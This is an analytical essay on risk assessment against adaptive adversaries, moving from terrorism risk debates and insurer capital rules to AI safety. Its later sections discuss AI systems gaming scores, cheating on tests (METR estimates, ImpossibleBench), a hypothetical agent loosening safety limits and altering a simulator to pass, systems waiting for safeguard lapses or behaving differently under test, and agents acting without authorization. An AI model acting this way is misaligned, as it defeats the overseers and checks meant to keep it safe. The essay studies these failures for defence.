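The Department of Homeland Security's bioterrorism assessment used event trees, which are branching diagrams with a probability on each branch. Some branches represented terrorists' choices, and experts supplied the probabilities. In 2008 a committee of the National Academies criticized this method in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change*. The committee advised the department to model terrorists as intelligent adversaries who observe defences and pursue their own objectives, and not to base decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected the deficiencies.

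In a paper published in January 2010, Parnell, Smith and Moxley of the US Military Academy at West Point compared treating an attacker's decisions as chance events with treating them as deliberate choices. In their alternative, the defender acts first, the attacker sees what the defender has done and chooses the option that best serves its objectives, and the defender then responds. Newswise quotes Parnell as saying that treating the attacker's decisions as chance events can produce a different ranking of risks and may underestimate them.

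Channels A, B and C show both errors. With fixed demand probabilities, the three risks look almost equal and their total stays within the budget. But if an attacker who wants to succeed chooses the channel, C is the most dangerous by a factor of ten.

An attacker with other objectives might choose a different channel. Parnell's method therefore requires analysts to know what the attacker wants, and they can get that wrong too. He and his colleagues thought probabilistic analysis still had an important role in assessing what adversaries can do, how vulnerable the targets are and what a successful attack would lead to.

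In *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk*, Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) reviewed the available methods after the National Academies' criticism and thought no single one was likely to be enough. They defended attack probabilities by arguing that every probability depends on what the person assigning it knows. In their view, an engineer's probability for a pump failure and an intelligence analyst's probability for an attack are fundamentally the same kind of judgment, made on current evidence.

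There is a practical case for assigning probabilities to an adversary's actions, because an agency with a fixed budget has to divide it somehow. If it spends more on ports than on stadiums, it is often acting on a belief about which is more likely to be attacked, even if nobody writes the belief down. Stating the probability at least lets others criticize it.

### Attackers who respond to the estimate

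Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, reject the comparison with engineered systems. An attacker who learns the defender's estimates may use them, whereas an earthquake does not respond to a forecast.

Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. One attacker avoids the top two because the defender may be ready for them and the bottom two because they seem too unlikely to succeed, and carries out the third. The ranking is self-defeating because the attacks at the top now have no chance of happening. Another attacker, who has no idea which attack would work, tries the one the defender considers most likely to succeed. The ranking is then self-fulfilling, and a random ranking would have predicted the attack equally well.

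Keeping the estimates secret would prevent both problems, but Brown and Cox give other reasons for doubt that secrecy would not remove. One is that the attacker chooses when to strike, so the probability that an attack succeeds "given that it occurs" depends on how long the attacker is willing to wait.

If a target's defences vary from day to day, so that an attack's chance of success is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, an attacker who strikes on a random day succeeds half the time. One who waits for a day when the chance is at least 0.9 needs ten days on average and succeeds 95 percent of the time. The defences are the same in both cases, so an analyst who studied only the defences could not tell which figure to use.

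A leak rate can mislead in the same way. If channel C's safeguards fail on one demand in 100 because technicians switch them off for maintenance one day in 100, an optimizer that could recognize a maintenance day and wait for it would get through every time.

### The two-target example

Brown and Cox also construct a case where a reasonable prediction of the attacker's behaviour leads to the wrong defence. An attacker has the resources for only one attack and has two possible targets. Both sides know that an attack would succeed with probability 0.3 on the hard target and 0.6 on the easy one. A successful attack on an undefended target kills a million people.

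The defender can protect one target heavily, which reduces the deaths from a successful attack there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, which reduces the deaths from a successful attack on either to 200,000. The attacker cares only about success and picks the target where an attack is more likely to succeed.

If the attacker learns nothing more, it chooses the easy target, so the defender should protect only that target. Expected deaths are then 0.6 × 100,000 = 60,000, compared with 120,000 if the defender splits its protection.

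Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether an attack on the easy target would work, but cannot do the same for the hard one.

1. With probability 0.6, the attacker learns that the attack would work and goes ahead.
2. With probability 0.4, it learns that the attack would fail and tries the hard target instead, where it succeeds with probability 0.3.
3. Protecting only the easy target saves 900,000 lives if the attack comes there and none if it comes at the hard target. The expected number saved is 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000.
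4. Splitting the protection saves 800,000 lives wherever an attack succeeds. The expected number saved is 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000.

Splitting is now better by 36,000 lives, although the defender's information about the two targets has not changed. The attacker's research does not always reverse the decision. If the research could only change the chance of success to 0.8 or 0.4 for the easy target and to 0.35 or 0.25 for the hard one, the attacker would always choose the easy target, and protecting that target alone would still be right.

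Often the defender does not know what research the attacker can do. Brown and Cox recommend that the defender then consider every set of attack probabilities consistent with what it does know. They call this collection an uncertainty set. In the example, if the attacker can do no research, the probability of an attack is 1 for the easy target and 0 for the hard one. If it can research only the easy target, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. If it can research both and prefers the hard target when both attacks would work, they are 0.42 and 0.3.

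Robust optimization means choosing the defence whose highest expected loss, over the whole uncertainty set, is as low as possible. Brown and Cox's figures imply these expected deaths:

| What the attacker can research | Protect hard target | Protect easy target | Split protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither target | 600,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Easy target only | 612,000 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
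| Both targets | 450,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |
| Highest | 612,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Robust optimization selects split protection, which never leads to more than 144,000 expected deaths. If the attacker cannot do research, split protection leads to 60,000 more expected deaths than protecting the easy target alone.

Someone who shares Ezell's view could respond that the defender should assign a probability to the attacker's research as well. If the only open question is whether the attacker can research the easy target, splitting is better when the probability that it can is above 0.625, and protecting the easy target alone is better when the probability is lower. Brown and Cox themselves say that analysts should model the attacker's research, with decision trees or game trees, instead of putting a probability directly on the attack. Robust optimization is most useful when nobody has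 good grounds for saying whether the probability is 0.5 or 0.8.

Brown and Cox conclude from the example that the risk is lowest when the attacker can research both targets, but this is doubtful. Their reason is that the attacker then gives up 28 percent of the time, which lowers the probability of an attack to 0.72. However, it gives up only when an attack would have failed, so the probability of a successful attack is also 0.72, compared with 0.6 when it can do no research.

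### When past attacks are a poor guide

A long record of attacks might seem to be a better basis for probabilities than expert opinion. Brown and Cox answer with invented data on two types of attack:

| Attackers | Type 1: successes | Type 2: successes |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

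The defender does not know there are two groups of attackers and sees only the bottom row. Type 1 attacks appear to be about four times as likely to succeed, so the defender strengthens its defences against them. But the overall figure for type 1 is high only because elite attackers carried out most of those attacks. Within each group, type 2 attacks are about twice as likely to succeed as type 1 attacks. If the new defences push attackers toward type 2, each group's success rate roughly doubles.

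The data don't explain why elite attackers, who supposedly knew that type 2 attacks worked more often, chose type 1 in 1,000 of 1,011 cases. They may have had another reason to prefer type 1, such as greater damage, in which case they might not switch to type 2 so readily. Even so, a success rate from past attacks depends on who attacked what and may not hold once the attackers change their plans, so it is a nominal bound at best, however many attacks the record contains.

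### What each side conceded and what it did not

Ezell and Collins objected in a letter to the journal. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) quote and answer several of the letter's points.

One objection was that intelligence analysts obviously consider what terrorists know when assessing the probability of an attack. Brown and Cox reply that analysts cannot account for knowledge they lack. This reply is too strong if it means that the defender cannot assign any probability. In the two-target example, the defender does not know what the attacker's research will show, but can calculate that the attacker will choose the easy target with probability 0.6. The reply is more convincing when the defender has not thought of the relevant possibility, as with the two groups of attackers hidden in the historical record.

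Ezell's strongest objection is that simple examples do not prove that Brown and Cox's methods would work at the scale of real terrorism risk analysis. Brown and Cox reply that a single counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. It is enough to refute the claim that the three-factor formula is a reliable guide to dividing defences. But the examples do not show how often the formula leads to bad decisions in practice, or whether robust optimization would do better across thousands of targets.

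The two sides also disagreed about how well anyone can predict conflict. Ezell cited a crisis-warning system funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, with standards of 80 percent accuracy and 70 percent precision. Brown and Cox responded with a published evaluation in which simple models came close to those figures largely by predicting that existing conditions would continue. Models that relied only on the past would miss every new outbreak and every ending. This matters even more for catastrophes, because a model that always predicted no catastrophe could be right for decades and still be useless for setting a failure budget.

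Brown and Cox go further, citing the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research to claim that expert forecasts of political events are slightly less useful than random guesses. Those forecasts concern what nations, combatants and political leaders will do. This evidence is a reason to be cautious about attack probabilities, but it does not show that every estimate based on specific intelligence is worthless.

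Much of the disagreement is about what the probabilities are for. A defender can state a probability of attack under the present defences, and it may be a reasonable summary of the evidence. But to divide a budget, the defender needs to know how that probability would change under each possible division, which the three-factor formula does not include.

### Risk assessment for AI systems

Researchers have begun to adapt probabilistic risk assessment for AI. In Wisakanto and colleagues' 2025 framework, assessors start from a list of the AI system's capabilities, its knowledge and what its surroundings allow it to do. They trace how each of these could lead to harm in society, then assign the harm a likelihood band and a severity band. They record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate, and a software tool combines the results into a report card.

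Likelihood bands are easier to defend than exact figures when data are scarce, and written assumptions let others check the reasoning. But to assign a band to deliberate harm by an AI system, assessors must still predict the system's choices, so Brown and Cox's objections apply. The system might have read published risk assessments during training, or come across its developer's internal ones, and could plan around them. A system that handles millions of requests can also wait for one where its safeguards lapse.

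Engineers can run copies of the same AI system thousands of times, vary its inputs and restrict what it can read, which nobody can do with a terrorist group. Repeated trials can answer some questions about behaviour by measurement, and restricting the system's information can limit the kind of research that changed the best defence in the two-target example. But the measurements are only nominal bounds if the system behaves differently when it recognizes a test, which Dalrymple and colleagues warn is hard to rule out.

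A developer could instead specify an attacker, as the NRC does for saboteurs. It would describe the most capable behaviour it needs to guard against, including the AI system's tools and information and any help from people or other AI systems. It would then have to show that the safeguards hold against every attempt within that description, without estimating how likely an attempt is. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a mathematical version of this, with proofs that cover all inputs.

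This approach can require expensive safeguards that prove unnecessary if the system never attempts anything harmful, and it offers no protection against attempts that nobody thought to include in the description. A result of "high assurance" also can't be used in a failure budget, which needs a number. The assessor could estimate the probability that the safeguards fail against each attempt in the description and use the highest. This probability would measure how well the safeguards work, assuming that an attempt takes place.

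The assumed probability of an attempt greatly affects how much protection is needed. If an optimizer is certain to make one attempt a year on channel A, B or C, the operator has to cut C's leak rate by a factor of about 33 and B's by a factor of a little over 3 to guarantee a budget of 3 × 10⁻⁴. If the operator believes that the probability of an attempt is at most 3 percent, the present safeguards are sufficient, because 0.03 times C's leak rate of 10⁻² is exactly 3 × 10⁻⁴. The operator would save the entire cost of the improvements, but meeting the budget would depend on correctly predicting what the optimizer will choose to do.

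## Evidence that risk moves to the weakest limit

An operator who has to predict an optimizer's choices can look at how people and AI systems have responded to limits. Economists have measured what terrorists did after airports began screening passengers, and what insurance companies bought under a rule that treated bonds of different risk alike. The evidence on AI systems is newer and harder to interpret, partly because many of their failures look accidental.

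### Attacks after airport screening

US airports installed metal detectors and tightened passenger screening in the early 1970s after a series of hijackings. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) used quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988 to estimate the effects. They found that these measures reduced hijackings and diplomatic incidents but increased assassinations, kidnappings and barricade missions, in which attackers hold hostages inside a building. In the long run, fortifying embassies reduced barricade missions but increased assassinations.

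Their method, vector autoregression, predicts the number of attacks of each type from recent numbers of every type, so it can detect whether one type tends to replace another or rise along with it. They also used intervention analysis, which estimates how far each series shifted once a policy began. This is more informative than comparing averages before and after, because terrorism comes in waves. But the detectors were introduced only once, with no comparison case without them, so anything else that changed for terrorists at about the same time could distort the estimate.

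The study also counts attacks without measuring how much harm each one does. The kidnapping of one diplomat and the hijacking of a full airliner each count as one attack, so total harm could fall even if attacks moved elsewhere.

In *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism*, Sandler, Enders and Cauley (1990) argued that a rational terrorist who finds one kind of attack more costly will switch to others. Enders told the University of Alabama, in *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*, that the switch would be to similar types of attack. According to the US National Science Foundation, Sandler said that hostage-taking increased at poorly protected facilities, and that after embassies were fortified, assassinations of officials and soldiers increased outside the protected compounds. These remarks come close to describing a search for the weakest limit. The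 published estimates are weaker evidence of one, because they sort attacks by type rather than by how well each target was guarded.

CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that rates crime-prevention methods, summarizes a 2006 review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley that combined five studies of airport security. On average, tighter security was associated with about 6.25 fewer hijackings and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds per unit of time. The two figures nearly cancel out, and the combined effect was not statistically significant. This result is consistent with complete displacement, but also with a modest fall or rise in total attacks. The five studies are not independent tests, because four of them used data from the same period, 1968 to 1988. Public Safety Canada reports that the reviewers found almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism measures of any kind.

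Other researchers doubt that displacement is inevitable. *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) found that new hijacking attempts became less likely after metal detectors and police appeared at passenger checkpoints. The study covered only hijackings, so it could not show whether the people deterred did something else instead.

Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, tested displacement more directly by studying groups that had attacked aviation before the detectors arrived. An increase in attacks by groups that never targeted aircraft cannot be displacement from hijacking. They found both displacement and its opposite, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits, where a protective measure also reduces offences it was not aimed at. So when an engineer tightens one channel, some blocked attempts may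 not reappear in another.

### Insurers and the riskiest bonds in each class

Insurance companies do not want their bonds to default, so their behaviour is a better parallel for a system that causes harm as a by-product. US regulators require insurers to hold capital against possible investment losses, and they set the amount by sorting bonds into six categories by credit rating. In the period that Becker and Ivashina (2012) studied in *Reaching for Yield in the Bond Market*, insurers had to hold $0.30 for every $100 of bonds rated AAA, AA or A (Category 1), $0.96 for BBB bonds (Category 2) and $16.96 for CCC bonds (Category 5).

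Bonds in the same category carried the same capital charge but differed in risk. Becker and Ivashina measured that risk by the price of credit default swaps, which are contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. In Category 1, the 25 percent of borrowers with the cheapest swaps had a 1 percent chance of falling to a lower category in the next calendar quarter. For the 25 percent with the most expensive swaps, the chance was 6 percent. The riskier bonds generally paid more, so an insurer could earn more without holding more capital.

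Becker and Ivashina compared insurers with mutual funds and pension funds, which do not face these capital rules. Before the financial crisis, insurers held 63 percent of the three groups' combined holdings in the lowest-yielding quarter of bonds in Categories 1 and 2, and 86 percent in the highest-yielding quarter. Among newly issued bonds in these categories, insurers held a 7 percent higher fraction for each additional percentage point of yield. The relationship remained after Becker and Ivashina accounted for the bond's rating, year of issue, size and duration.

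Across categories, by contrast, insurers preferred the safer ones. The rule reduced the risk it measured, but insurers took on more of the risk it did not measure. The bonds they favoured fluctuated more than others and earned no better returns, so their riskier choices did not reflect superior skill.

The insurers' preference for high yields disappeared in the second half of 2007, as the crisis began, and returned in the second half of 2009. A fixed taste for high yields would not explain this timing. The preference was stronger among insurers with less capital to spare, as one would expect if they were working around the rule. Becker and Ivashina reported the same central finding in the 2015 *Journal of Finance* version.

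However, nobody randomly assigned insurers to different rules, and the capital charges stayed the same throughout the study. The study can show where risk collects under a fixed limit, but not how risk moves when a regulator tightens one. Enders and Sandler observed a limit being tightened but had no unaffected group for comparison. Each study partly makes up for the other's weaknesses, though they concern very different decisions.

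A capital charge of $0.30 may be enough for an average bond in Category 1 but too little for the bonds insurers choose. Splitting the category would help, but only until insurers found the riskiest bonds in each new part. *Insurance companies and the growth of corporate loans securitization* (2022) makes a similar argument about collateralized loan obligations, which bundle corporate loans and divide the bundle into slices of different risk. Insurers' holdings grew almost ninefold in a decade, to $125 billion in 2019. They preferred middle slices to the safest ones, and the study attributes this to capital rules that measure risk too coarsely.

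### The nearest unblocked strategy

AI safety researchers expect an optimizer to get around prohibitions in much the same way. Suppose a system ranks its possible plans by how well they serve its objective, and the highest-ranked plan is harmful. If its developers forbid that plan, the system takes the next one on the list. Plans that differ only slightly from the forbidden one tend to score well for the same reasons, so the system is likely to choose a close variant that the ban doesn't cover and that may be equally harmful. Researchers call this the nearest unblocked strategy.

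In the hypothetical system with channels A, B and C, the operator might respond to an optimizer by closing C. The optimizer would then send its one attempt through B, where safeguards fail once in 1,000 attempts. The worst-case probability of catastrophe would fall tenfold, to 10⁻³, but would still be more than three times the failure budget of 3 × 10⁻⁴. If the operator also closed B, only A would be left, the probability of catastrophe would be 10⁻⁴, and the system would meet its budget.

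Two prohibitions are enough here because there are only three channels. The argument applies only when there are too many alternatives for anyone to list and developers cannot state exactly what they want to exclude. Banning the centre square in tic-tac-toe does not create this problem, because anyone can check the other eight squares.

Douglas Lenat used an early program called Eurisko to design fleets for a naval war game with published rules. The rules required some ships to stay behind the battle as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships for this, so that a damaged ship at the front could swap places with a fresh one from the rear. For the 1982 tournament, the organizers made the swap slower. Eurisko then designed a ship that sank itself when damaged, so that it would not make the rest of the fleet less agile. Lenat reported that the new rules created more loopholes than they removed. This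 is a single anecdote from the program's designer, but both tactics dealt with the same problem of damaged ships, as the argument would predict.

The argument is less convincing for a system that can infer why a plan is forbidden. A child scolded for breaking a white vase does not usually conclude that breaking blue vases is allowed, and a language model trained on human writing may generalize in a similar way. One ban could then remove a whole family of harmful plans, much like the diffusion of benefits in crime prevention. Experiments are needed to test whether a ban would have this effect when a close variant of the forbidden plan is highly rewarded.

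### Competence and a fixed objective

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, gives conditions under which patching cannot keep up. In their model, a designer writes an objective before the agent learns about its environment. The objective scores only outcomes, not how the agent brings them about. The agent then learns exactly how the world works and chooses the plan with the highest expected score.

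Marklund and colleagues compare two kinds of uninformed agent. One knows nothing about the world or the designer's wishes, so it does little good but also little harm. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network would probably fall over and stay there. The other understands the world but pursues an arbitrary objective, which makes it far more dangerous because it could rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. They call a result catastrophic if its average value to the designer falls below a threshold between these two cases.

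Their main theorem concerns how much the designer must convey to stay above that threshold. Let I be the number of bits of information that the written objective contains about the designer's true preferences. Let p be the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome it aimed for. Staying above the threshold requires

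I ≥ D / p.

D measures the distance between the threshold and the value of pursuing an arbitrary objective. It grows as safe outcomes become rarer.

A simplified case shows why the designer must divide by p. Suppose possible outcomes fall into a billion groups, and only one group will turn out to be achievable. The designer doesn't know which one when writing the objective, so the objective has to identify a safe outcome in every group. That takes a billion times as much information as identifying a safe outcome in one group.

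Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the relevant value for an arbitrary objective is 0.001, on a scale where the designer's ideal is 1. D is then about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the objective must contain about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. Supplying that much data is possible, but all of it would have to be information about what the designer wants, and most data contain little of that. Marklund and colleagues expect the requirement to be far larger. They suggest that describing one outcome for a software agent might take terabytes, and that the designer might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. The claim that no real designer could supply enough information therefore depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

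The requirement also depends on how far preferences generalize. The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues extend it to clusters of equally good outcomes, and argue that the requirement stays just as large if all the outcomes in a cluster are achievable or unachievable together. That assumption is strong, because an agent that cannot bring about one safe outcome can often bring about a similar one. The designer would then need to supply much less.

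In their example, a power company's software agent behaves much like the insurers. The company tells the agent to reduce the number of outages and keep passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that happen when a sensor reading crosses a limit, so the agent loosens the limits, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The company then has fewer small outages but a greater chance of a catastrophic blackout, a risk the objective does not count. An agent acting at random would be unlikely to get even one change accepted. The company could forbid these tricks once it knew about them, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible tricks to exclude in advance.

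The example is hypothetical, and the theorem describes an agent that maximizes its objective perfectly. Developers often train an AI system for a limited time and then freeze it. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that such a system does not explicitly optimize an objective once it is in use, and leave open the conditions under which it would be safe.

### Experiments on flawed scores

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) tested what happens when a language model is trained to pursue a flawed score. Developers train language models partly with reward models, which predict how highly people would rate an answer. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones to imitate its ratings. They then optimized a language model to score well on one of the smaller reward models and recorded the scores it received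 from both that model and the large one.

At first both scores rose. With further optimization, the smaller model's score kept rising while the large model's score fell. For the simplest method, which generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the gain in the large model's score followed the formula

gain = d × (α − β × d).

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the language model's original behaviour, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The gain is greatest at d = α / (2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Larger reward models made the decline less severe.

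Researchers later found the same problem under other conditions. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, observed a similar decline with methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, combined several reward models so that one could compensate for another's errors. This reduced the problem but did not eliminate it, because the reward models shared some errors and the optimized language model exploited them.

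These experiments support the claim that optimization finds errors in a score, including errors that several scorers share. They used language models that are now old, and the damage was limited to worse answers. None of them tested whether a language model takes another harmful route when one is blocked.

METR, which tests advanced AI systems, estimates each model's time horizon. This is the length of task the model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours depending on how METR scored cheating. A model that cheats looks much more capable when its cheated runs count as successes rather than failures.

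The difference is about 24-fold, but METR fits a curve to results on tasks of different lengths, and a few results on the longest tasks can change the estimate a great deal. The ratio therefore does not mean that the model cheated 24 times as often as it solved a task honestly. METR did not regard the figures as robust. They do suggest that many apparent successes on long tasks came from cheating, which would be an example of the by-product mechanism because the model raised its score through a weakness in the scoring. The two figures do not show whether the model would have found another weakness if METR had fixed that one.

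OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed incidents in 2026 in which their AI agents acted without authorization against other organizations' systems.

### Failures that look incoherent

The opposing view is that advanced AI systems will mostly fail by accident. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task at least 30 times and asked whether they went wrong in the same way each time. They divided the error into two parts:

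error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in a model's average behaviour. A model that always picks the same wrong answer has high bias and no variance, while one that picks a different answer each time has high variance. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error, so 0 means a model's errors are completely consistent and 1 means they are completely inconsistent.

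In tests of Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, errors became more inconsistent the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety.

Harder questions also require more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues separated length from difficulty by comparing a model's shorter and longer attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but substantially more incoherent. The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions they tended to be less consistent, although this trend was noisy.

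Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the minimum of a mathematical function, a simple version of teaching a model to be an optimizer. As the models grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance. The larger models had learned to aim for the minimum but still could not reliably follow a long path to it. They expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

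If they are right, a failure budget built for random failures is more useful than the previous examples suggest. Demands would not shift toward channel C merely because it had the weakest safeguards. The operator would still need to check whether failures became more common as tasks grew longer, but could measure that.

Hägele and colleagues themselves give the most important of several reasons to limit this conclusion. They believe that their tasks had no meaningful mismatch between what training rewarded and what people wanted. Where one exists, they worry that it would come to dominate the errors of more capable models, because other sources of error would shrink. Their experiments therefore provide little evidence about the situation that concerns Marklund and colleagues, or about METR's cheating results, where the score and the intended task differed.

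Their measure is also a poor guide to rare failures. For software repairs, they score each test of the model's code as 1 if the code passes and 0 if it fails, and compare the result with a perfect score of 1. If the code passes a given test with probability p:

1. The average squared error is 1 − p, since only failures count and each counts as 1.
2. The average score is p, so the squared bias is (1 − p)².
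3. The variance is p × (1 − p).
4. Variance divided by error is therefore p.

On a single test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so a system that passes a safety check 9,999 times in 10,000 would score 0.9999. It would get the same score whether its one failure was a random slip or it had waited for the one occasion when it could get away with breaking the rule. High incoherence is therefore not reassuring when the failure budget allows only a few failures in 10,000. This property of the formula does not explain the trend that Hägele and colleagues found, because models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about longest, which would lower incoherence, not raise it.

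Varied behaviour can also serve a consistent objective. An optimizer can cheat in a different way on each of five attempts and score high every time. Error-incoherence can also change greatly while a model's systematic error (squared bias) stays the same. If variance drops from 0.10 to 0.01 and squared bias stays at 0.10, total error falls from 0.20 to 0.11 and the model becomes far less incoherent. If squared bias and variance both double, error-incoherence doesn't change, so the operator needs both absolute figures.

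Hägele and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. A language model produces a path through a vast space of possible states, and only a tiny fraction of systems that do this optimize a fixed objective. This argument is less persuasive because developers train systems on tasks that reward systematic pursuit of a goal, rather than picking systems at random. A more practical reason is that small errors accumulate over a long task unless something corrects them. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. They note that an agent acting in the world often cannot undo a step and try again.

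All of these models date from 2025, and capabilities have advanced considerably since then. The results are good evidence that longer reasoning does not automatically make a model's errors more consistent, but weaker evidence about how current agents behave when breaking a rule would raise their score.

### Separating random from directed failure

The most direct test is to tighten one channel and watch the others. Suppose a test system makes hazardous attempts in channels A, B and C, and engineers strengthen the safeguards on C. If attempts arise at random, their numbers in A and B should stay about the same. If the system responds to the safeguards, attempts should fall in C and rise elsewhere. The displacement ratio is

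(rise in attempts elsewhere) / (fall in attempts in the tightened channel).

A ratio near 0 means no displacement, 1 means that every lost attempt reappeared in another channel, and a negative ratio means a diffusion of benefits. Lum, Kennedy and Sherley's averages for airport security give a ratio of 6.8 / 6.25, or about 1.1, subject to the uncertainties already described.

The improvement helps even at a ratio of 1. B's safeguards are ten times as reliable as C's, so an attempt that moves from C to B is only a tenth as likely to succeed. Engineers should therefore record attempts separately from the failures they cause. They should also tighten channels in a random order across many copies of the system, so that they don't mistake an unrelated change in workload for displacement.

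Other observations can help when the engineers cannot change the safeguards one at a time:

| Observation | Random failures | Directed failures |
|---|---|---|
| Where attempts occur | Follow the ordinary workload | Cluster where safeguards are weak |
| Effect on the system's score | Usually lower it | Often raise it |
| Engineers remove the reward for a violation | Rate stays about the same | Rate falls |
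| The system learns that a safeguard is off | Rate of attempts stays about the same | Attempts rise in that channel |

*ImpossibleBench*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, gives models programming tasks whose automated tests contradict the written instructions. An honest solution fails the tests, so a pass shows that the model put the score ahead of the instructions. Random errors would seldom produce a pass, since most broken code fails any test. An evaluator could use these tasks to look for displacement by blocking the most common way of passing and checking whether another becomes more frequent.

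None of these observations shows why a system shifts its work between channels. If stronger safeguards make channel C slower, a system that optimizes only for speed will move its work to another channel, and its displacement ratio will resemble that of a system attempting sabotage. The distinction hardly matters for a failure budget, because the demand frequencies depend on the safeguards in both cases. A system that recognizes the test is a more serious problem, since it could wait until deployment to shift its attempts.

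Another obstacle is the number of trials needed. If a channel fails once in 10,000 runs, observing ten failures takes about 100,000 runs, and detecting a modest change between two versions of the safeguards takes more. Attempts and minor violations, such as cheating on a test, are more common than failures and therefore easier to measure. But using them to predict catastrophes assumes that a system responds to small opportunities the same way it responds to large ones.

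## Dividing protection for the worst case

Until tests can show whether a system directs its failures, its operator has to decide where to put protection without knowing. If hazardous demands arrive at random, the operator should minimize the random-failure total, the sum of demand frequency times leak rate (d_k × l_k) over all channels. If an optimizer picks the channel for a single attempt, the operator should minimize the largest leak rate instead. This second rule, called worst-case allocation, is a form of the robust optimization that Brown and Cox recommend, with an uncertainty set that contains every possible distribution of attempts among the channels.

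In either case, the operator has limited resources, such as money or engineers' time. The best way to divide them depends on how much each unit achieves.

### Concentrating or spreading effort

Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, worked out the best way to divide effort against random risk and against a strategic adversary, meaning one that responds to the defences. They solved both problems for linear returns, where each unit of effort spent on a site reduces the potential damage there by the same amount. The best policy is to concentrate effort where it has the most impact if the risk is random, and to spread it so that the most vulnerable sites become less vulnerable if the adversary is strategic. Neither policy matches proportional division, which they describe as common practice.

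Suppose channels A, B and C each start with a leak rate of 1 percent, and each unit of effort lowers one channel's leak rate by 0.1 percentage points. The operator has ten units. The demand frequencies are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, as before.

| Division | Effort on A, B, C | Leak rates | Random-failure total | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 10, 0, 0 | 0%, 1%, 1% | 0.10% | 1% |
| Proportional to demand | 9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.10%, 0.91%, 0.99% | 0.18% | 0.99% |
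| Spread | 3.3, 3.3, 3.3 | 0.67% in each | 0.67% | 0.67% |

A unit spent on A prevents ten times as many random failures as a unit spent on B, so A should get every unit until its leak rate reaches zero. Proportional division allows nearly twice as many random failures as concentrating on A, and it barely improves the worst case.

*Allocating multiple defensive resources in a zero-sum game setting* (Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum, 2012) gives a formula for the worst-case division. Let b_i be the damage an attack would do at site i with no protection, and let a_i be the amount that one unit of effort takes off that damage. The defender picks the lowest common damage level θ that its total effort allows. It puts (b_i − θ) / a_i units of effort into each site where b_i is above θ and none into the others.

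A larger budget lowers θ, so no site loses protection when the defender gets more money, which is convenient for an operator who adds safeguards over several years. This is no longer guaranteed when there are two kinds of resource. In one of the paper's examples, site 1 would suffer damage of 2 and site 2 damage of 1, and the defender has a single guard. The guard takes 1 off the damage at site 1 or 0.6 off the damage at site 2, so the defender puts it at site 1, leaving damage of 1 at each site. The defender then gets two cameras, each of which takes 0.8 off at site 1 but only 0.2 at site 2. The best division now puts both cameras at site 1 and moves the guard to site 2, leaving damage of 0.4 at each. If the guard has to stay at site 1, the defender can't get the worst damage below 0.68, even by splitting the cameras' time between the sites.

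In this model, the attacker chooses without seeing the defences. The worst-case division and the expected damage would not change if the attacker saw them first, so the defender gains nothing by keeping the division secret.

### When each unit of effort cuts a leak rate by a constant factor

With linear returns, enough effort brings a leak rate to zero, which is rarely realistic. Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, instead assume that each unit of effort cuts an attack's chance of success by a constant factor. If the factor is ten, a channel with leak rate u_k before any safeguards has a leak rate of

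l_k = u_k × 10^(−e_k)

after e_k units of effort.

The cost-minimizing shares relied on the same assumption, and here a tenfold cut takes one unit of effort in every channel. The best division against random risk therefore makes d_k × l_k equal in every channel that receives effort.

For a strategic system, only the highest leak rate counts.

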